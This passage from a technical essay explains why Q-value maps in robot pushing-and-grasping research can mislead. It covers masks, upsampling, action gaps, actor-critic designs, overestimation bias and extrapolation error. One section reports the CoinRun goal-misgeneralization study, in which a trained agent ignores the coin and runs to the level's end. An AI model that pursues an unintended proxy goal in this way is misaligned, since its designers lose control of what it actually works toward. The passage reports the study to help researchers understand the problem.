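Looking at the map without its mask helps only if the robot tried actions outside the mask during training. Ren and colleagues also use a mask to keep the robot from exploring empty areas, so their network's values for bare table are extrapolated from places with objects. Mokhtar (2022), in *Self-Supervised Learning for Joint Pushing and Grasping Policies in Highly Cluttered Environments*, left the mask of all objects out of training so that the robot would explore more widely, and added it only afterwards. Mokhtar also rebuilt an earlier system and found that its faulty masks consistently led to invalid actions, so an odd bright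 patch can come from the mask rather than the network.

Some pictures combine the predicted values with more than a mask. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Grasping the Invisible* (Yang, Liang and Choi, 2020), a robot searches for an object buried under others. It multiplies three maps: the network's push values, a hand-made map that favours the edges of clutter, and a map that lowers the score around the last three failed pushes. Suppose the network predicts 0.9 for one place and 0.5 for another, the clutter map gives them 0.2 and 0.8, and neither is near a failed push. The products are 0.18 and 0.40, so the place with the lower predicted value looks brighter.

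Once the target is visible, Yang and colleagues feed its outline to the network, and a push aimed across the outline earns a reward even if it frees no space. The brightness around the target then does come from the network, but the outline already supplied the target's location.

### Enlarging and smoothing

Many networks compute their values on a coarse grid and enlarge the result to the size of the input. The networks of Zeng and colleagues end with bilinear upsampling, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of the nearest old ones. A fourfold enlargement inserts 0.35, 0.5 and 0.65 between neighbouring values of 0.2 and 0.8. The resulting smooth slope contains only two predictions, even though it looks like detailed knowledge of the scene.

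The pixels added when a map is enlarged are averages of the coarse values, so none can exceed the largest of those values, and the peak stays at a point of the coarse grid. Ren and colleagues point out that a robot that picks the highest pixel can therefore select positions only at the coarser resolution. If a network computed 28 by 28 values and enlarged them to 224 by 224 pixels of 2 mm each, the robot would choose among 784 positions spaced 16 mm apart, even though the picture would show 50,176 pixels. A 16 mm step is large for a gripper that has to fit between two blocks.

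Ren and colleagues added links that carry fine detail from the early layers to the output. They suspect that low resolution contributed to the poor results of one system they compared with theirs, although the systems also differed in other ways.

Smoothing a finished map for publication is riskier, because the robot never uses the smoothed version. In a row of pixels with values 0, 1.0, 0, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0, the robot acts at the second pixel, which has the highest value. If an illustrator replaces each value with the average of itself and its two neighbours, the second pixel drops to 0.33 and the fifth stays at 0.7, so the fifth is now the brightest even though the robot won't act there.

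### The action gap

The action gap is the value of the best action minus the value of the second best:

$$\text{gap}(s) = Q(s,a_1) - Q(s,a_2)$$

The gap is 5 for values of 0, 5 and 10, and 0.02 for values of 9.98, 10.00 and 10.02. Printing the gap beside each of the two identical pictures would let readers tell them apart.

The gap matters because the values are estimates. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) points out that small errors can make the wrong action look best. If each estimate may be off by 0.05 in either direction, either action could be the better one when the gap is 0.02, but not when it is 5. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) notes that a small gap makes choosing the wrong action more likely but also means that less value is lost by doing so.

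The loss is small only if the robot makes the mistake once. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) also raises this limitation. Suppose the best action is worth 10, the discount factor is 0.99, and a useless push that moves nothing is worth 9.9. Choosing the push once loses 0.1. But the push leaves the scene unchanged, so a greedy robot that overrates it will keep choosing it and never collect any reward. Zeng and colleagues knew that their robot could get stuck this way, so they let the networks keep learning slowly during tests. As a result, even an unchanged scene could produce a slightly different map after each attempt.

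On a pixel map, the second-best action is usually the same push started 2 mm away, so its value is almost the same as the best action's. If the best pixel on a red obstacle has a value of 0.90, its neighbour 0.899 and the best pixel on a green obstacle 0.40, the gap between the top two actions is only 0.001. The gap between the obstacles, which is 0.50, shows how firmly the robot prefers the red one. Similarly, the gap between the best push and the best grasp shows how close the robot was to grasping instead.

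Some training methods deliberately widen the gap between the best action's value and the others. Bellemare and colleagues tested one that, during training, subtracts from each value a fraction α of its distance from the best value. On 60 Atari games, where a single action usually has little effect, it did significantly better than standard Q-learning on 37 and worse on one. In the ideal case, the best value stays the same and every distance from it is divided by 1 − α. With α at 0.9, values of 9.98, 10.00 and 10.02 become 9.62, 9.82 and 10.02. The best action doesn't change, but the lower values no longer equal the expected return, and part of the contrast in the map comes from the training method.

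### What the caption must state

The caption should first give the units, meaning the reward rule and the discount factor, and then the range of values and which end of the colour scale is high. Zhou and colleagues use lighter colours for higher values, while the fixture maps use darker ones. The caption should also state which push direction the map shows, or how the map combines several, and describe any mask, enlargement or smoothing.

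Readers also need to know how the frames were chosen. If the brightest pixel lies on the movable obstacle in six scenes out of ten, a figure showing only those six can make the network look perfect. Choosing frames at random avoids this, and so does plotting a whole run. Bellemare and colleagues, for example, plotted the best value and the action gap at every step of one game of Space Invaders.

For an invented map of pushes, a sufficient caption could read:

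> The maps show predicted return, with a reward of 1 for each successful grasp, no reward for pushes, and a discount factor of 0.5. All panels use the same scale, from 0 (dark) to 2 (light). Each pixel shows the highest value among 16 push directions, and the arrow shows the direction at the brightest pixel. The 28 × 28 values were enlarged to 224 × 224 without a mask or smoothing. The highest value is 0.92, and the highest on any other object is 0.61. The panels show the opening frames of four test runs drawn at random from 50.

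## Whether the map shows what decides the robot's action

Even a map with a complete caption supports a claim about the robot's choice only if the robot uses the mapped values to pick its action. In Visual Pushing for Grasping and Spatial Action Maps, the map arguably determines the choice, because it is the network's output and the policy takes the action with the highest value.

### The argument for faithfulness

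A researcher calculates a saliency map after the fact, and the robot would act the same way without it. A value map is a step in the robot's own computation. In the system of Zeng and colleagues, the program compares all the predictions and selects

$$a^* = \arg\max_{(\psi,\,p)} Q(s,\psi,p)$$

where *p* is the pixel and ψ is the primitive together with its direction. If someone overwrote the value of a dark pixel with a number above the current maximum, the arm would act at that pixel instead. The map is therefore a cause of the choice, as well as a sign of it.

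Only the position of the maximum affects the robot's choice. If three pushes have predicted values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the robot picks the third, as it would if the values were 20, 50 and 90, or 0.88, 0.89 and 0.90. Seeing a robot always act at the brightest pixel is therefore no evidence that the value there is correct, or that the order of the other pixels is informative.

The argument also holds only if the map is complete. The robot of Xia and colleagues compares its driving maps, which cover the floor plan, with its pushing maps, which cover the camera image. If the best push on the red obstacle has a value of 0.80 and the best spot on the floor plan has 0.85, the robot drives to that spot. A reader who saw only the pushing maps would wrongly expect a push. The map must also include the effect of any later step that changes the comparison, such as a mask or the coordinator in OPG-Policy,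 which can choose a grasp even when the best push has a higher value.

### From the highest value to the movement

Xia and colleagues' robot passes the chosen pixel to a motion planner, a program that searches for a collision-free path. For a push, the planner first looks for a path that brings the gripper to the chosen point, then for a straight movement in the chosen direction. If it finds no path to the point, the robot does nothing in that step.

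A rejected push can still look bright, as can any action that changes nothing. With the discount factor of 0.99 used here, and ignoring the limit of 25 steps per run, a point the arm can never reach should have 99% of the value of the best action.

Xia and colleagues also turned off the arm planner's collision checks during training and turned them on for evaluation, so the planner could reject paths it would have accepted in training. This did little harm to the map-based version, which scored lower in evaluation than in training on one of five tasks and higher on the other four. Planner failures were a bigger problem when the researchers moved a trained policy to a robot with a larger base. The new robot typically drove so close to a door that the arm planner had no room to find a path. After 20,000 more training episodes, the robot stopped further away and the planner succeeded much more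 often. For robots like these, the map shows which action the policy requests, but readers need a log of planner failures to know how often the robot carried it out.

Random exploration weakens the link in a different way. If a robot takes a random action with probability ε, drawn evenly from *N* possible actions, it takes the highest-valued action with probability

$$P(a^*) = 1-\varepsilon+\frac{\varepsilon}{N}$$

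Xia and colleagues began training with ε at 0.8, so an early map predicts the action only about 20% of the time. Zeng and colleagues ended training with ε at 0.1, where the map predicts a single action 90% of the time but ten in a row only 35% of the time. A recording made during training can therefore show the robot acting at dark pixels even though nothing is wrong with the map.

In tests, Zeng and colleagues' robot chose the action with the highest predicted value, but its networks kept learning at a tenth of the training rate so that the robot wouldn't get stuck. Suppose the best push has a predicted value of 0.80 and another has 0.79. The robot tries the first push and nothing moves. The reward is 0 and the best value in the unchanged scene is still 0.80, so the update pulls the prediction towards 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40. Once the prediction drops below 0.79, the robot tries the other push.

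The researchers also considered lowering the weight of actions the robot had already tried, but judged this inefficient with so many pixels, because the robot could then try almost the same push 2 mm away. Updating the network, by contrast, also changes the predicted values for similar places.

The map still determines each action, provided that it was computed with the network's weights at that moment. Zeng and colleagues restored the original weights before each test run, so a map recomputed from those weights is right for the first action of a run but may be wrong for later actions, once the weights have changed. The safest record is the map that the program saved when it chose the action.

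### When an actor picks the action

In many agents, a learned actor picks the action, and a critic only helps to train the actor. Xia and colleagues built a version of their robot that works this way. The actor outputs one target, either a place to drive to or a point in the camera image with a direction to push. A researcher could score a grid of points with the critic and draw a map much like the other version's. But the robot would still act at the actor's point, even if the critic gave another point a higher value.

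This design can work well, even though a value map would not determine the robot's choices. In the task with the red and green obstacles, the version with an actor reached the goal in 79% of runs on average, compared with 58% for the version with value maps.

HACMan splits the choice of action between its actor and its critic, so a map of the critic's values determines the contact point, given the motions that the actor outputs.

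A common training method called proximal policy optimization, or PPO, shows how loose the connection between actor and critic can be. Its critic predicts a value *V(s)* for the whole situation and doesn't compare actions. In simplified form, training compares this prediction with what happened one step later:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

A positive δ means the action turned out better than the critic predicted, so training makes the actor more likely to choose it again. A negative δ makes the action less likely. After training, the actor needs only the image to choose an action, so deleting the critic's output would not change what the agent does.

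### The CoinRun experiment

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an actor and its critic can favour different places. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin, which ends the level. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The agent trained with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels and learned to reach the end reliably.

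When the researchers then placed the coin at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles competently. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues something other than the intended goal. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the failure much less common. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved that training for the highest average return can permit such failures if the levels that would expose them are rare enough. They found that training on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return is more robust.

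To find out what the critic's predictions depended on, Langosco and colleagues ran it on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a visible coin and some without. Its average prediction was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no significant difference at any stage. Saliency maps of the critic's output highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin.

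In an ordinary level, the actor and the critic seem to agree, because running right also takes the character to the wall. To separate the two, the researchers let the character pass through the end wall. The character kept moving right and passed through the wall all 114 times it got there. In a typical run, the critic's prediction was highest at around step 35, when the character was just to the left of the wall. An actor pursuing the critic's highest predictions would have stayed at the wall or returned to it.

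Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor had learned to move right, the critic had learned to value reaching the wall, and neither had learned to pursue the coin. The actor and critic differed even though they shared most of their network, with separate parts only after the convolutional layers.

The test is artificial because the agent had never passed through a wall in training, and the critic's predictions beyond it may be close to arbitrary. But it shows that the match between values and behaviour in ordinary levels didn't come from the actor following the critic. Any agent that runs to the right would have matched those values.

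Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, give one reason why the actor and critic can rely on different features. They compare two levels of another game, Ninja, that start the same except for their colours. The correct first action in both is to move right, but a trained agent needs 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other, and it receives the reward of 10 only at the end. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first level is worth 7.9 at the start and the second 6.1. The critic has to tell the levels apart to predict these values, and it can use the background colour to do so, while the actor can ignore the background. A critic may therefore give high values because of something that has no influence on the actor.

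The CoinRun critic gives one number for a whole image, so a researcher couldn't use it to draw a value map over points in the scene. The critic in Xia and colleagues' robot scores individual actions, and Soft Actor-Critic trains the robot's actor to choose actions that the critic rates highly. The actor and critic should therefore agree more often than in CoinRun, at least in familiar scenes, so the figure of 114 out of 114 doesn't apply to this robot. It also isn't evidence against Visual Pushing for Grasping, which has no actor. But CoinRun still shows that a critic's map and a robot's behaviour can match in every familiar scene even if the map doesn't determine what the robot does.

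### Critics that steer generative policies

In several robot systems from 2026, a critic influences the final action but doesn't determine it alone. These robots have a generative policy, a network trained on demonstrations that turns random noise into a short sequence of movements. Different noise produces different sequences in the same scene. The researchers leave this policy unchanged and train a critic to choose among its proposals or to adjust them.

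Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, had a policy propose two sequences of movements at a time. A small network, trained on the outcomes of the policy's earlier attempts, predicted each sequence's chance of success. The robot carried out the first eight movements of the higher-scoring sequence before the policy proposed two more. In simulation, the policy succeeded in 78.8% of attempts on its own, 77.5% with a random choice between the two proposals and 82.3% with the learned scores, so the gain came from the scores rather than from having a second proposal. On a real arm, success rose from 44.7% to 67.3% over three tasks with 50 trials each, although the gain on one task was too small to rule out chance.

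With *K* proposals, the robot's choice is

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a\,\in\,\{a_1,\dots,a_K\}} Q(s,a)$$

The robot takes the highest-valued action among the policy's proposals, so it may not take the action that is brightest on a map of the critic's values across the whole scene. Suppose the map is brightest at the handle of a mug, with a value of 0.9, and the policy proposes two grasps of the rim, with values of 0.5 and 0.6. The robot takes the grasp worth 0.6. If each proposal has a 5% chance of being the handle, the chance that at least one of two proposals is the handle is 1 − 0.95², or about 10%. With ten proposals, the chance is about 40%.

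*Best-of-Q* (2026), which uses the same method for agents built on vision-language models, calls the absence of a workable proposal a "hard ceiling" on performance. A map of such a critic's values can support a claim about what the robot chooses only if it marks the proposals and their scores. The colours elsewhere show how the critic would rate actions that the robot didn't consider.

Two examples in *JevVLA* (2026) show that the highest score can correctly identify the action a robot takes without indicating whether the task will succeed. In a simulated task, the robot had to put orange blocks in pink bowls. The policy's first proposal led to failure, but the scoring system chose another proposal that it rated 0.207 higher, and the robot completed the task. In the other example, the robot had to put orange blocks in a white bowl. The system again replaced the first proposal, this time with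 one it rated 0.373 higher. Despite this larger advantage, the robot put a yellow bowl in the white one and left the orange block outside.

A critic can also change a proposal while the policy is still generating it. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Guided Action Flow*, used a policy that turns noise into a sequence of 50 movements in ten rounds. In each round, the program estimates the finished sequence and calculates which small change would raise the critic's value fastest. It then adds a small step in that direction:

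$$x_{\text{new}} = x - \Delta\,v + \frac{\Delta}{\beta}\,\text{clip}\big(\nabla_{\hat a} Q(s,\hat a)\big)$$

Here *x* is the unfinished sequence, Δ is the step size, and *v* is the policy's own direction of change. The program subtracts *v* because it runs the process from noise back to actions. *â* is the estimate of the finished sequence, and ∇*Q* is the direction in which its value rises fastest. Clipping limits the length of the correction, and β, which the researchers set to 2, scales it down.

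On six tasks with a real robot, this raised success from 60.0% to 82.5%. On three tasks where the researchers measured the corrections, the typical correction was only 3 to 5% of the distance between two of the policy's own proposals for the same scene. Corrections of the same size in random directions lowered success on those tasks by 13.3 percentage points, while the critic's corrections raised it by 25. The direction of the critic's corrections clearly mattered, but the policy and its random noise still determined most of each movement.

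This kind of steering depends more on the slope of the critic's values near the policy's proposal than on where those values are highest. Suppose a robot can push at any position along a 100 cm shelf. The critic's values have a low peak at 35 cm and a much higher one at 80 cm, and the policy proposes 30 cm. The correction might move the push to 31 cm, towards the low peak. A map would be brightest at 80 cm, so a reader would expect the push there, almost half a metre from where it happens.

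A better picture would show the proposal with and without the correction, both starting from the same noise, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues did when they measured the corrections. A map over the scene would also have to simplify what the critic scores. Each of the 50 movements has seven joint settings and one gripper setting, so a single pixel would have to stand for one particular sequence of 400 numbers.

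*GUARD* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave the critic more influence by scaling its corrections to be about as large, on average, as the policy's own steps. The critic's value combines the reward for success with a penalty for entering situations unlike those in the policy's training data. A bright action could therefore be one that leads to success or one that keeps the robot in familiar situations.

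The program also steers by a cautious estimate of each action's value. It trains five critics and subtracts half the standard deviation of their predictions from the average. If four critics predict 0.9 for an action and the fifth predicts 0.4, the average is 0.8 and the cautious estimate is 0.7. If all five predict 0.75 for another action, its average and cautious estimate are both 0.75. A map of the average would show the first action as brighter, although the steering favours the second.

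In simulation, the method raised average success on four tasks for a robot hand from 60% to 96%. On a real hand, it raised success from 20% to 60% at rotating a screwdriver and from 70% to 95% at turning one upright below the palm. But when the hand turned the screwdriver upright above the palm, success fell from six of 20 trials to two. The screwdriver often rotated partway through the movement, which had rarely happened in the simulation where the critics learned. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the critics couldn't predict this rotation and so didn't supply the right correction. The critics did influence the robot's actions in that task, but their values were probably wrong.

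## Where the predicted values are wrong

A map can correctly show which action the robot will take next and still show the wrong value for it. Suppose the network predicts 1.2 for a push that is worth 0.4, and 0.9 for the next best action. The greedy robot makes the push and collects 0.4 on average, a third of the predicted value. Such errors arise partly because each attempt corrects only a small part of the map, and partly because of how Q-learning builds its training targets.

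### One trained pixel per attempt

Each attempt in Visual Pushing for Grasping shows the result of only one action, so training corrects the predicted value at only one pixel. Zeng and colleagues set the training error to zero at every other pixel in the 32 maps.

Their real arm learned from fewer than 2,000 attempts, but it has 1,605,632 candidate actions for a single picture of the table. Even if the blocks had never moved, the arm would have tried only about one candidate in 800. Because the blocks moved all the time, nearly every value on a map is for an action the robot has never taken in that scene. The system also trains repeatedly on stored attempts, which gets more out of each one but adds no new actions. Wu and colleagues had more data per pixel for the vehicle in Spatial Action Maps. They trained it on fewer than 60,000 samples, or at most about 6.5 for each of its 9,216 possible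 destinations, but the samples came from many different room layouts.

The network predicts values for the other pixels by generalising from similar-looking places, which reduces the training data needed but also causes errors. If two blocks look identical but one sticks to the table, the network gives both the same value. A failed grasp of the stuck block then lowers the predicted value for the loose one too.

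Enlarging the map adds another error, which Chau found after adapting Visual Pushing for Grasping to a sorting task. The network computes a 20 by 20 grid of values and interpolates the rest. Suppose the correct values are 0.8 at one grid point, 0.2 at the next, and 0.8 at a pixel halfway between them. If the network has both grid points correct, interpolation gives the pixel 0.5. To raise it to 0.8, a training step might add 0.3 to each grid point, which brings them to 1.1 and 0.5. Both are now too high, and the first may become the brightest point on the map.

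### Why the highest prediction tends to be too high

Suppose a scene offers 100 equally good actions, each with a true value of 1.0. The network's predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, so some are too high, others are too low, and on average they are right. The highest prediction is nevertheless almost certain to be one with a large upward error. The highest of 100 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so

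$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a Q(s,a)\big] \approx 1.0 + 2.51 \times 0.1 \approx 1.25$$

The robot acts at the brightest pixel, where the map predicts a value of 1.25, but it gets only 1.0 on average. The map therefore overestimates the value at the pixel that draws the reader's attention. A pixel that the reader picked before looking at the map would not have this bias.

The overestimate also grows with the number of actions. With 10 actions the highest prediction averages 1.15, and with 1,605,632 it would average about 1.50. The average should be lower than 1.50 in real maps because neighbouring pixels have similar errors. Their predictions draw on overlapping parts of the image, and many are averages of the same grid points. If the 100 actions formed ten patches of ten pixels, with the same error throughout each patch, there would be only ten independent errors, and the highest prediction would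 average 1.15, as it does with 10 actions.

Correlation doesn't remove the problem, though. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved a minimum for the bias that does not require independent errors. If *m* actions are equally good, and their errors cancel out across the actions but have an average square of *C*, the highest prediction is too high by at least

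$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{m-1}}$$

With 100 actions and an average squared error of 0.01, the minimum is 0.01. It is far below 0.25 because it must hold even for the most favourable pattern of errors.

When all the actions are equally good, the robot loses nothing by choosing an overrated one. But suppose one action is worth 1.0 and the network predicts it exactly, while its predictions for 100 others, each worth 0.9, have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of those 100 predictions averages 1.15, so the robot will almost always choose one of the worse actions.

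The standard remedy is double Q-learning, which van Hasselt introduced in 2010. It trains two sets of estimates, using one to select the action and the other to estimate its value. If their errors are independent, the second set is no more likely to overestimate the selected action than any other. In the example with 100 equal actions, its estimate for the selected action would average 1.0.

Van Hasselt and colleagues adapted the idea to deep Q-networks, which already kept an older copy of the network to stabilise training. Their version, Double DQN, uses the target

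$$y = r + \gamma\, Q_{\text{old}}\big(s',\ \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big)$$

On Atari games, the original DQN predicted far more reward than its agents collected, and in two extreme cases the agents' scores dropped when the overestimation began. Double DQN selects the next action with the current network and evaluates it with an older copy of that network. Its predictions were much closer to the real returns, and it scored higher on several games.

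An older copy of a network still shares many of its errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found that Double DQN overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games. They trained two sets of estimates that evaluated each other's choices, which reduced overestimation in 42 of the games and improved performance in 47. When they put the two sets in completely separate networks, the predictions often became too low.

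Double Q-learning can underestimate because the first set of estimates sometimes selects a poor action, and a fair evaluation of that action is lower than the best action's value. If the best action is worth 1.0, the alternative is worth 0.5, and the first set selects the wrong one a fifth of the time, the second set's evaluations average 0.9. More accurate values also didn't guarantee better play. The separate networks beat Double DQN by 23% on an overall score, while the version that shared most of its layers beat it by 31%.

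The two founding map systems differ in how well they protect against overestimated values. Wu and colleagues trained with the Double DQN target, which was designed to reduce overestimation. Zeng and colleagues used ordinary Q-learning and mentioned double Q-learning as a possible extension, so the brightest pixels in their maps have less of this protection.

### How errors spread to earlier actions

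Q-learning trains each prediction on a target that includes the network's own prediction for the next scene, which is called bootstrapping. If the prediction for the next scene is too high, the target is too high by that error multiplied by the discount factor, and training passes the discounted error to the predicted value of the earlier action.

Suppose every later scene also offers 100 equally good actions, with errors of the same size as before. Choosing the maximum adds an excess of 0.25 each time. If *e* is the total excess in the highest prediction, then

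$$e = 0.25 + \gamma e, \quad\text{so}\quad e = \frac{0.25}{1-\gamma}$$

No single step adds more than 0.25, but the excess is 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5 and 25 with a discount factor of 0.99.

Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that in practice the overestimates differ between situations and actions. If they were all the same size, the robot's choices would not change. Because they differ, bootstrapping also passes back wrong information about which situations are better than others.

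Chau's value maps overestimated returns in a sorting task where a simulated robot pushed six objects into two goal regions. The robot earned 2 for each object it delivered and 10 for finishing, and lost 0.5 for a push that changed nothing, so no return could exceed 22. With a discount factor of 0.99, the adapted version of Visual Pushing for Grasping predicted values between 50 and 55 after 40,000 training steps. Only 19% of its pushes changed the scene, and it solved none of the 40 test scenes. With a discount factor of 0.5, the values didn't diverge, but most predictions in a typical test run still exceeded the real returns.

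Chau then switched to a network without the coarse grid and added double Q-learning. With the discount factor still at 0.99, the best version solved 95% of the test scenes. Its predictions were now often too low, especially early in a run, and Chau suspects that training stopped before they had risen far enough. When Chau removed double Q-learning but kept the new network, the values diverged. Chau trained each configuration only once, so small differences between them mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain the divergence.

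Agents with an actor have the same problem. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, showed that critics overestimate in simulated walking and hopping tasks. An older copy of the critic helped little, because the actor changes slowly and the two copies stay too similar. They trained two critics instead and used the lower prediction in the target:

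$$y = r + \gamma \min\big(Q_1(s',a'),\ Q_2(s',a')\big)$$

Using the lower of two critics' predictions limits overestimation but can make values too low. If both critics have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lower prediction averages about 0.06 below the true value. Fujimoto and colleagues accept this because the actor avoids underrated actions, so underestimates are less likely to spread. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) treats the underestimation as a problem and describes a variant that mixes the lower prediction with the average of the two.

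The lower prediction also falls as the critics disagree more. Suppose two actions are each worth 0.8. Both critics predict 0.8 for the first action, but they predict 0.6 and 1.0 for the second. A map of the lower prediction shows 0.8 and 0.6, so the second action looks worse only because the critics disagree about it.

Gupta and colleagues used their cautious estimate both to steer their robot hand and in the training targets for their five critics. This guards against errors that only some of the critics make, but not against errors that all five share, which are a real possibility when they learn from the same simulated experience. If all five predict 0.9 for a movement that fails on the real hand, the cautious estimate is also 0.9.

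Training on the returns that the robot collected avoids bootstrapping. *V-VLAPS* (Ren, Salamatian and colleagues, 2026) did this for a program that searches through possible robot actions before choosing one. The resulting values describe the policy that made the recordings, and that policy may be worse than the one the robot follows later. Across five sets of simulated tasks, the search did about as well overall with the values as without them. In many of the hard failures, the search ran out of time at its first decision, where the predicted values barely differed.

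### High values without evidence

A network predicts a value for every action, including actions unlike any in its training data. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, by Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), calls the resulting mistakes extrapolation error.

In one experiment, two agents learned to control a simulated one-legged hopper at the same time, using the same algorithm and data. The only difference was that one agent chose the actions and the other just learned from the recordings. The second agent performed much worse in every trial, and its predicted values became unstable. In another experiment, an agent learned from a million steps recorded by an expert. It soon came to prefer actions the expert hadn't taken, because the network gave them high values, and it failed to learn the task.

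An agent that chooses its own actions can correct an overestimated action value by trying the action, getting a worse result than predicted and lowering the prediction. An agent that learns only from recordings can't make this correction because it can't try the action.

A robot has the same difficulty when it meets something new after training ends. The arm that Zeng and colleagues trained on toy blocks handled new objects of similar shapes but struggled with completely new shapes and with reflective objects that gave no depth readings. The network still produces a full map for such a scene, and a value of 0.9 on a shiny can looks the same as a value of 0.9 on a block, even though the network trained on blocks and never on cans.

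One remedy is to let the robot choose only actions that resemble the recorded ones, as Fujimoto, Meger and Precup did. Another is to lower the values of unfamiliar actions during training. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual training error:

$$\text{loss} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big] + \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)$$

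The first term fits the values of recorded actions to their targets *y*. The second term, a penalty weighted by α, lowers the values of actions drawn from μ, which favours actions the policy tends to choose, and raises the values of recorded actions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on learning from fixed data, explains that the data anchor the values of recorded actions, so the penalty mostly lowers high values that the data don't support. On complex datasets, the method often reached two to five times the final return of earlier methods.

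Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a strong enough penalty, the policy's average predicted value in a situation is no higher than its true value. They don't prove this for each action, and actions that are common in the data may still have values that are too high. The value shown by a single bright pixel on a map from a critic trained with this penalty is therefore not a reliable lower bound on the return.

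The penalty can also hide good actions. Suppose an untried push is worth 0.8 and the network would have predicted 0.7. If the penalty lowers the prediction to 0.3, the map shows a good push as a poor one. *ALOE* (2026), on robots that keep learning from real-world experience, describes a related problem with critics that score only the overall situation or task progress. If the robot learns a new way to recover from a mistake, such a critic may undervalue the recovery because the older data contains nothing similar. *ALOE* instead trains a critic to evaluate individual actions under the current policy, and attributes most of the improvement in its tests on four real tasks to this design.

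In Guided Action Flow, Yang and colleagues steered a robot's movements with a critic that also learned from recordings. They trained it with implicit Q-learning, which computes its targets only from recorded actions, so the critic's estimates for unrecorded actions don't enter them. The critic can still be wrong about unfamiliar actions, but the steering made only small changes to the policy's proposals, which probably kept most of the actions it scored close to familiar ones. A map that used the same critic to score actions across the whole scene would not be limited in this way.

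### What a dim region means

An area may be dark on the map because the robot has never acted there or anywhere similar, rather than because it has learned to avoid that area. The low value may then be left over from the network's random starting weights, or come from a penalty on unfamiliar actions.

Training corrects dark areas less reliably than bright ones. When a greedy robot tries an overrated pixel, the result reveals the error, but the robot passes over underrated pixels. Chau notes that random exploration in Visual Pushing for Grasping only chooses between a push and a grasp. The arm then goes to the brightest pixel for that action. A good push in a dark spot therefore remains untried, even during exploration, unless a success at a similar-looking place raises its value.

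In the task with the red and green obstacles, a green obstacle that appears dark on the map, with a value of 0.1, could mean that the robot pushed green obstacles many times and they never moved, or that a few early successes with red ones led it to stop trying green ones. Only a record of where the robot acted during training shows which happened.

Sometimes the value can indicate which explanation is more likely. A harmless push against a fixed obstacle only delays the best action by one step, so with a discount factor of 0.5 it should be worth half as much. If the best action is worth 0.9 and the map shows 0.05 for the push instead of 0.45, the prediction is wrong, and one likely cause is that the robot has tried too few such pushes.

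### Why a low training error is not enough

Researchers often report a low training error. In Q-learning, this error measures how far a prediction is from the reward plus the discounted prediction for the next scene. Predictions can agree with one another, and so give a low error, while still being far from the real returns.

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, give two reasons why a small training error doesn't guarantee accurate values. The first is that errors in the prediction and its target can cancel. If every prediction is too high by 100 and the discount factor is 0.99, the prediction for the current action is too high by 100 and its target by 99, so the training error is only 1. If the predictions were too high or too low by 1 at random, the training error would also be about 1, even though the errors in the values would be a hundred times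 smaller.

Missing data can hide an error completely. Suppose no action ever earns a reward, so every correct value is 0. The recordings contain one push, which moves a block to the wall, and nothing after it. If the network predicts 99 for that push and 100 for the best action at the wall, the training error is zero, because with a discount factor of 0.99 the target for the push is 0.99 × 100 = 99. Both values are badly wrong, but only trying an action at the wall would reveal this.

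The same pattern appeared in standard simulated control tasks. A method that directly minimised the inconsistency between predictions achieved a lower training error than an iterative method closer to ordinary Q-learning, but its values were less accurate. This was true even when the data came from the policy being evaluated, and the gap was wider when the data came from a different policy.

The training error for a value map covers only the pixels where the robot acted, so it leaves out nearly all of the map. Measuring how far a prediction is from the true value requires carrying out the action, letting the robot continue with its policy and adding up the discounted rewards, which is easiest in a simulator.

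## Why the map does not give the reason for a high value

Suppose the predicted value for pushing the red obstacle is 0.8, and many trials confirm it. A reader still can't tell from the map why the push is worth 0.8. The obstacle may slide aside and let the robot through. The push may earn a bonus whether or not it clears the way. Or the push may achieve nothing, and the value may come from a detour the robot takes afterwards.

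Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give claims about reasons a precise meaning. Roughly, an agent acts in order to bring about an outcome when another action would be just as good for it if that action were also guaranteed to bring about the outcome. Suppose the way were guaranteed to open even if the robot drove straight ahead. If driving straight ahead would then be just as good as pushing, the robot pushes in order to open the way. If pushing would still be better because it earns a bonus, opening the way is at most part of the reason. A value map compares actions only in the scene as it is, so it can't show whether the robot would still prefer to push under such a guarantee.

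### Two routes with the same value

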